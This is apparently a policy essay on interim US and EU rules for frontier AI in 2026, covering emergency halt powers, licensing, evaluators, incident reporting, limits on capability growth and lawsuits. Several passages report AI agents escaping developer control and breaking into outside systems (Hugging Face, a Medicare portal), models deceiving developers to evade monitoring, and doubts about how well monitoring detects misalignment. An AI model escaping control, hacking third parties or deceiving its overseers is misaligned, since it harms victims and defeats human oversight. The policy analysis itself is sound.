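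Lawmakers can also make rules easier to change. Verfassungsblog suggests letting the Commission update parts of the AI Act without new legislation, and letting a central AI office order temporary measures in an emergency. Officials would gain power at the expense of elected politicians, though the Parliament and member states' governments could still object or take that power back. Companies would also face some legal uncertainty.

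### Waiting when rivals don't

The calculations above treat deployment as a single decision, but several developers make it separately. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system with the same flaw, and a second unsafe system would add no further harm. The expected loss of 15 then comes whatever the first developer does. Deploying is still worth 5, but waiting is now worth

9.5 − 15 = −5.5

So a developer that cares about everyone's safety, and would have waited if it were alone, does better to deploy. Waiting can still help if people use the extra time, as they could when Anthropic held back Mythos, but it preserves the full option value only if every developer that could cause the harm also waits.

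## The case for binding interim controls

If waiting protects people only when every developer waits, a rule needs to bind them all. Supporters of binding interim controls want governments to adopt temporary, legally binding rules now. They fear irreversible harm, which a law passed afterwards could not repair. They also think a company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its rivals. And a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

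Outside inspection has the same weakness if it depends on the company's permission. METR's staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic. But readers commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project pointed out that a company can allow such access while the findings are harmless and restrict it once they would interfere with training. Bank examiners have a right of entry by law, so a bank can't refuse them.

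Leading AI companies sometimes hold back without a law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic that month in promising to develop AI more slowly, and that OpenAI suspended training of its strongest models. But these pledges don't bind other developers, and nobody outside the two companies can enforce them.

The US government has also been controlling releases without a clear law. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. In the Center for American Progress's view, the administration's later go-ahead made government approval a formal practice. Companies therefore have their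 own reason to want a statute, which could specify what officials may forbid, for how long, and how companies can appeal.

### Halting a dangerous model

The most detailed design for an emergency power is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

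The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this trigger might be to apply. The models had escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack, but nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same models might soon do something far worse. That argument seems reasonable, but a cautious official might wait for stronger evidence.

A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Keeping a model out of use for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The Secretary would have to lift an order early if the company met the conditions in it. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify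 the order, and could then go to court.

These expiry dates are a good answer to the worry that officials keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, because the company gets its model back if officials do nothing. The drawback is that a dangerous model could also come back this way, for example during a government shutdown. The US shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, almost as long as a provisional order. The summary also gives no expiry date for the power to issue orders, so that power would presumably last until Congress repealed it.

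A provisional order followed by a final one would last 135 days. The best open-weight model was recently 93 days behind the closed ones, so by the time both orders ran out, anyone might be able to download a model about as capable as the suspended one. Suspending a model gives defenders time to repair software, but they can't count on more time than rivals need to catch up.

An order also does nothing if the developer can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The requirement would help with models that run on the developer's own computers, but not with copies that other people have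 downloaded or stolen.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would make models harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, much like those in the FRONTIER Act. But under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving the danger to a court (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). An order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the company received it. While judges considered the case, the FRONTIER Act would keep the model suspended, but Anthropic's draft would presumably leave it available.

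Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and thinks the company's business interests prevailed. The first point is plausible, since officials delayed GPT-5.6 without proving anything to a judge. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through the act's emergency orders. Anthropic's motives deserve suspicion because it helped write the rule for stopping its own products, and requiring officials to go to court first would suit any company that sells models.

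### Approval before release

An emergency power lets a model stay on sale until the government finds it dangerous, whereas a licensing system keeps it off sale until a regulator approves it. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, 2026, would require such approval for advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval in advance matters most for open-weight models, because no order can recall them after release.

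The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement of this sort would carry real force only if the government's evaluators could keep pace with every frontier release. If five developers each released a model every 12 weeks, evaluators would have about 22 models to review each year. Two teams taking six weeks per review could finish only 17, so the queue would grow by four or five models a year. A third team would clear the queue at what seems a modest cost, but a government may struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want.

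The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* instead favours licensed private verifiers, arguing that "the tests don't exist yet" and government staff would have nothing to run.

Poor tests are a better argument against permanent bans than against short delays. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 16 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so regulators would hold up about six safe models for each dangerous one. If closer study could clear the safe ones within 45 days, the delay would be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than about six times as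 much harm as delaying a safe one that long. Permanently banning the safe models would do far more harm than delaying them. However, the test would miss four dangerous models, and official approval might make their users less careful.

Poor measurement is harder to work around when the law requires a precise judgement. Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the expected benefits were $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass with a 1% chance of catastrophe and fail with a 3% chance, a difference no current test can reliably detect.

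### Evaluators inside the companies

One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring approval before release wouldn't have covered it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would cover such models because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggested something similar to help rivals notice cheating sooner. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also favours independent monitors inside companies and wants the law to require them everywhere.

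The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private verification organisations instead. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

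The customer might choose the most lenient verifier, as with rating agencies. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, nonetheless wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risks, but could keep it if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

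That is stricter than anything the rating agencies faced before 2008. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct, so their main risk would be losing their licence. Anthropic's draft is weaker because evaluators would only need to register, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Developers could still influence the results by threatening to hire a different evaluator the next year.

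Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, but they might hope to work for one. They may also know less than the people they are checking, especially at first.

### Mandatory incident reports

Reporting incidents slows developers down less than any other control, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how dangerous a model will be. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to tell a new Commerce Department official when someone steals a model's weights, a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophic risk causes harm. They would also have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

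These definitions leave room for argument. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests, they were mostly carrying out the exercise they had been given. It isn't obvious whether this counts as loss of control, and the company with the most to lose from a report would be the first to decide. A temporary law could avoid this problem by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission, whatever the reason. This rule would hardly need an expiry date, because a permanent law would probably include it.

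### The proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Latest step in 2026 | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Private verifiers, power to block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Technical means of shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Registered evaluators, blocking through a court |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released December 2 | Government evaluators, safety standards, limits on growth |
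| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Approval before release |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. Besides providing for evaluators, it would let the Commerce Secretary block unacceptably dangerous models and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

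None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the July FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reports. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called an earlier draft of that bill the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Leaving stronger state laws in place is particularly sensible for an interim law, because a temporary federal law that replaced permanent state ones and then expired could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

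Interim laws can also take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it by the end of March 2027, which would be remarkably quick, they would start at the end of September 2028. A developer that released a new version every 12 weeks would have released six more by then. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers before that date. The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, so for a year and a half the government could stop a model but would have few of the inspections that might help it decide when to do so.

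The FRONTIER Act would also take time to implement. Under the July text, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the act does to establish that office. Officials could also raise the training-computation threshold at which the law applies to a model, but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a model below the threshold could become as dangerous as the ones the law was written for. An interim law could start sooner with duties that need no new standards, such as reporting break-ins and giving government evaluators access to existing records.

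None of these bills is likely to pass soon. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

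California may move first again. On December 7, state legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and required emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the House draft Bullock criticised could conflict with parts of the package.

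### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The signatories want the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. They argue that society may need the option to buy time. They aren't asking anyone to slow down now, although people often describe the statement as a call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

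The blogger TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. By one tally TheZvi reproduces, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. People who didn't sign may still agree, so these figures are weak evidence of what most employees think. Support among senior staff was much stronger, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so the statement was partly a company position as well as a warning from staff.

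Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement was far too soft. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would help once AI systems were improving themselves. TheZvi agrees that the wording is soft but thinks so many people signed because it let them support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on how bad the danger was.

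Other critics object to giving governments this power at all. Some see even the preparations as a step towards international tyranny, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's blog cited governments' conduct during the Covid pandemic as a reason not to trust them. Axios raises an economic objection, since about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

People also disagree about how much preparation the US needs. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down at short notice. Another reader replied that no statute mentions training runs or limits on capability, and that judges have become less willing to accept new uses of old emergency powers. They estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. This may be too pessimistic, since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate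 accounting only about eight months after Enron collapsed. Either way, it makes sense to draft the law before the next serious incident, because legislators in a hurry will probably use whatever text is ready.

### Limits on capability growth

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the pace of development directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this power would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

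The AI Futures Project has proposed a simpler rule under which companies could use only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. If the speed-up from AI were doubling every nine months, for example, the rule would initially halve it. One reader objected that developers often keep training a model after its first version, so regulators would struggle to decide when training had ended. The reader also worried that companies would build up capabilities without learning how well their alignment methods worked in practice.

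On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They describe an agreement among companies, which would need a law behind it to stop a company from leaving.

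Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the two words that actually come next probabilities of a half and an eighth. Its perplexity is

1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

which is what it would score if it were choosing at random among four words each time. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate cheaply, without having to invent difficult tests.

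Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at hacking. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at research or cyberattacks while hardly changing how well it predicts text.

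Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but they don't rule out limits altogether. A regulator could combine several tests, keep some of them secret, and limit inputs such as computing power. Inputs are easier to measure than abilities, though the EU's training threshold shows that such a limit can soon become outdated.

Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to growth limits than to the other controls. Incident reports and resident evaluators would barely slow an American company, so China would gain little from them. But if American developers are only a few months ahead, they could lose the lead to a limit that held them back for half a year. An agreement with China would avoid this, but each country would need to be able to check the other's compliance. The US didn't set up its agency for on-site nuclear inspections until 1988, after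 decades of arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. In the meantime, Congress could make American limits lapse automatically once a foreign developer caught up, but regulators would need a reliable way to compare the two countries' models.

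## The case for voluntary measures and existing law

Opponents of most of the binding controls before Congress fall into two groups. Some would rely on companies' own testing, safety policies and disclosures until lawmakers know enough to write good rules. They may fear losing control of AI as much as supporters of the FRONTIER Act do. Others think existing law already covers most of the harm AI could do, and would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict developers. They usually assume that AI will change society slowly enough for courts and officials to keep up.

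### Learning before legislating

Voluntary measures can change faster than law. The EU took eight months to postpone some deadlines, but a testing body can change its practice as soon as something goes wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped enabling internet access by default after Claude Mythos 5 acted against real organisations during an AISI test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

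Voluntary measures can also show lawmakers what works. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. When California required large developers to publish frameworks from January 2026, it copied what the leading companies already did, so there was little risk that developers would be unable to comply.

Companies may also admit more to people who can't punish them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and in return they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. But that system supplements strict aviation law, so it is weaker evidence for voluntary reporting where there is little law.

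### How the voluntary arrangements work

In a safety framework, a company lists abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against the thresholds and promises specific safeguards for any model that reaches one. The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the thresholds later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but a company could also change a threshold because its models were about to reach it.

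Anthropic's risk reports explain why it thinks its models are safe enough. The first, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it. METR then ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI and Chinese developers did not. Such assessments are voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline.

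Governments have testing agreements too. The US standards agency, NIST, arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews, according to a news report reposted in techyes' *Trump ai executive order*. AISI also tests models by agreement and has published some of its findings, including its own mistakes.

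### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main federal scheme, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The order bars officials from using these provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

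Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Recent versions of Claude Opus came out about 12 weeks apart, so a 90-day review could have taken longer than the gap between versions.

Officials had 60 days to design the scheme and finished in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. That is far quicker than any AI law in Europe or the American states. But the White House still hadn't published the scheme in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check what companies had agreed to do. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the order and objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

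The order's scope is so narrow that a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a biological virus wouldn't qualify for review. The order also doesn't specify what happens if a test finds a danger. In an interview with CIO Dive, Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked whether the government would then try to block the model or insist on changes.

It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. TechTarget (2026) doubts that companies bidding for government contracts can refuse it, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when officials asked. Informal pressure may therefore make the scheme stronger in practice than on paper, but the scheme lacks the hearings and time limits in the FRONTIER Act.

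### Outside reviews of Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR published its review on October 20 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed with the rating, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

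If models are safe mostly because they aren't very capable, the reassurance will expire as they improve. And a low rating tells readers little if the method would often give one anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is really high. The method rates it low 95% of the time when it is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. After a low rating, the chance that the risk is high is

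0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

So the rating has barely changed what anyone should believe. These numbers are invented, and METR gave no such estimate.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but if a company did veto a review, the public might never hear of it.

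METR got much more access for its next assessment but could publish less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

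A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could disagree about whether the models had reached the threshold, even though Anthropic had written it.

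### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and asked other frontier companies to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

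METR told the public that its host's report was inadequate, so its published findings don't seem like those of a captured auditor. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR needs its host's permission, while bank supervisors don't need permission from the banks they supervise.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that there may not yet be much to audit. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Mandatory audits would face the same problem.

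Supporters of voluntary review can point to evidence that an outsider with no legal powers can get a company to look harder, at least when the company is willing. While Anthropic was assembling test records for METR in August, it found some that its own earlier search had missed, which showed a fourth break-in. This break-in dated from January 2026, three months before the earliest one the company had disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

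### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than most industries publish about their failures. No law required OpenAI to publish the cases, since California's SB 53 only requires companies to report serious incidents to the state.

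However, the list was far from complete. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may not cover the same things, and OpenAI may still have been investigating some incidents. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the higher figure exceeds both what the company had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. That figure came out in an investigation backed by subpoenas, which a company can't lawfully ignore.

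The worst delay was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may not have known about the breach for part of that time, which would mean its monitoring had failed. Ordinary data-breach laws help little here because they mostly require whoever holds the data to report a breach, and the holder may not have noticed it.

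The public would know even less without voluntary disclosure. California's lawsuit, for example, draws on OpenAI's published reports. But using the reports in a lawsuit gives other companies a reason to publish less, because a developer that describes its failures in detail makes itself easier to sue, while a rival that publishes nothing may not be sued at all. A duty to disclose that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

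### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI follows the same pattern, society will have time to notice problems and fix them.

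Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model that is impossible to misuse. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. The email provider can detect fraud more easily because it can see the links and the thousands of identical messages. So they would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email services. They object to restricting powerful models to a few companies because the restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and leave society dependent on those companies.

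A hypothetical example shows the appeal of resilience. Suppose there are ten AI-assisted cyberattacks a year, six using American companies' models and four using foreign ones. A US rule that stops half of the attacks using American models leaves seven. Better defences that stop half of all attacks leave five. Doing both leaves three or four, so the example is a good argument for resilience but not against the rule.

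The break-ins of 2026 expose a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI can still suffer an AI-assisted attack in the meantime, and Hugging Face hadn't chosen to use the agents that broke into it. Hugging Face did detect the attack and begin containing it, while OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In that case the victim's defences worked better than the developer's monitoring, but the first two victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing.

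Executive Order 14409 includes some help for organisations with weak defences. It provides for a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and for wider access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Stronger defences are valuable no matter who built the model behind an attack, but they are much harder to achieve against a new biological virus.

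Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect much faster change. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed strong AGI. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are useful, and that governments should watch for a secret explosion in AI capabilities. Their original essay had already favoured incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Someone who accepts their view therefore has reason to oppose only those interim laws that restrict who may build or release models.

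### The laws that already apply

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is wary of new rules. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that society should deal with most problems as they arise. In later work on AI, he pointed to tools governments and victims already have, including product liability, recalls, consumer protection and civil rights law. He has since supported a "learning period" in which Congress would block most new state AI rules, and argued for it before a House subcommittee in May 2025. The Senate rejected a similar proposal that July.

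State attorneys general also say that existing law applies to AI, though most want new laws too. In 2025 the California Attorney General reminded businesses in advisories that AI doesn't exempt them from state law. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

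Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 over ChatGPT's safety. According to PPC Land (2026), the ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Attorney General relies on the state's deceptive practices act and the common law, so the case needed no AI statute.

Criminal law is a poorer fit. Executive Order 14409 tells federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, so it applies more readily to a criminal who directs an AI agent than to a company whose agents break in without instructions.

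### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, and a section of the Civil Code dating from 1872 lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

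Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He says it also missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He calls the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and obstructing his investigation. The court hasn't ruled on any of these allegations.

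If a company tells customers that it monitors its models closely and that turns out to be false, a state can sue it under existing law for making a misleading statement. Voluntary frameworks may therefore be more enforceable than they look, but company lawyers may respond by making the promises vaguer.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but Pusateri has a point about suing only one company, since a court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic or Meta, whose models also broke into outside systems. He said OpenAI wanted to advance safety standards for the entire industry, which a lawsuit against one company can't set.

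A lawsuit filed after the harm can still be useful. The state can demand documents and question employees under oath, which no voluntary reviewer can do. It can also ask for an injunction, a court order that would change how OpenAI runs its tests. If a judge granted one early, it could prevent another break-in, and other developers might tighten their own testing to avoid being sued.

Such cases are often slow and uncertain, though. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled California's public nuisance case for $305 million in 2019. An AI developer that released a new version every 12 weeks would release about 82 versions in those 19 years. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the state's claim.

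The penalties could also be small. The Unfair Competition Law caps them at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, though it would be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them. AI developers usually have this advantage. Liability works badly when a company might escape being sued or couldn't pay for all the harm it caused.

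Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so a company that always had to pay for its accidents would take it. But if victims can trace the accident to the company and win in court only 40% of the time, the precaution saves the company an expected $40 million, which is less than it costs, so the company is better off financially without it.

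For a catastrophe, the company's ability to pay matters more than its chance of losing in court. If the harm would be $1 trillion and the company is worth $100 billion, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it is worth. The company would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on that reduction, even if it were certain to lose in court and society would gain five times as much.

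## How earlier stopgap rules worked

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent harm that a company could never pay for. In other fields, governments have sometimes dealt with that problem by adopting stopgap rules while they decided what the law should be. At other times they have deliberately left a new technology unregulated. The US has done both since 1974, with very different results.

### Recombinant DNA

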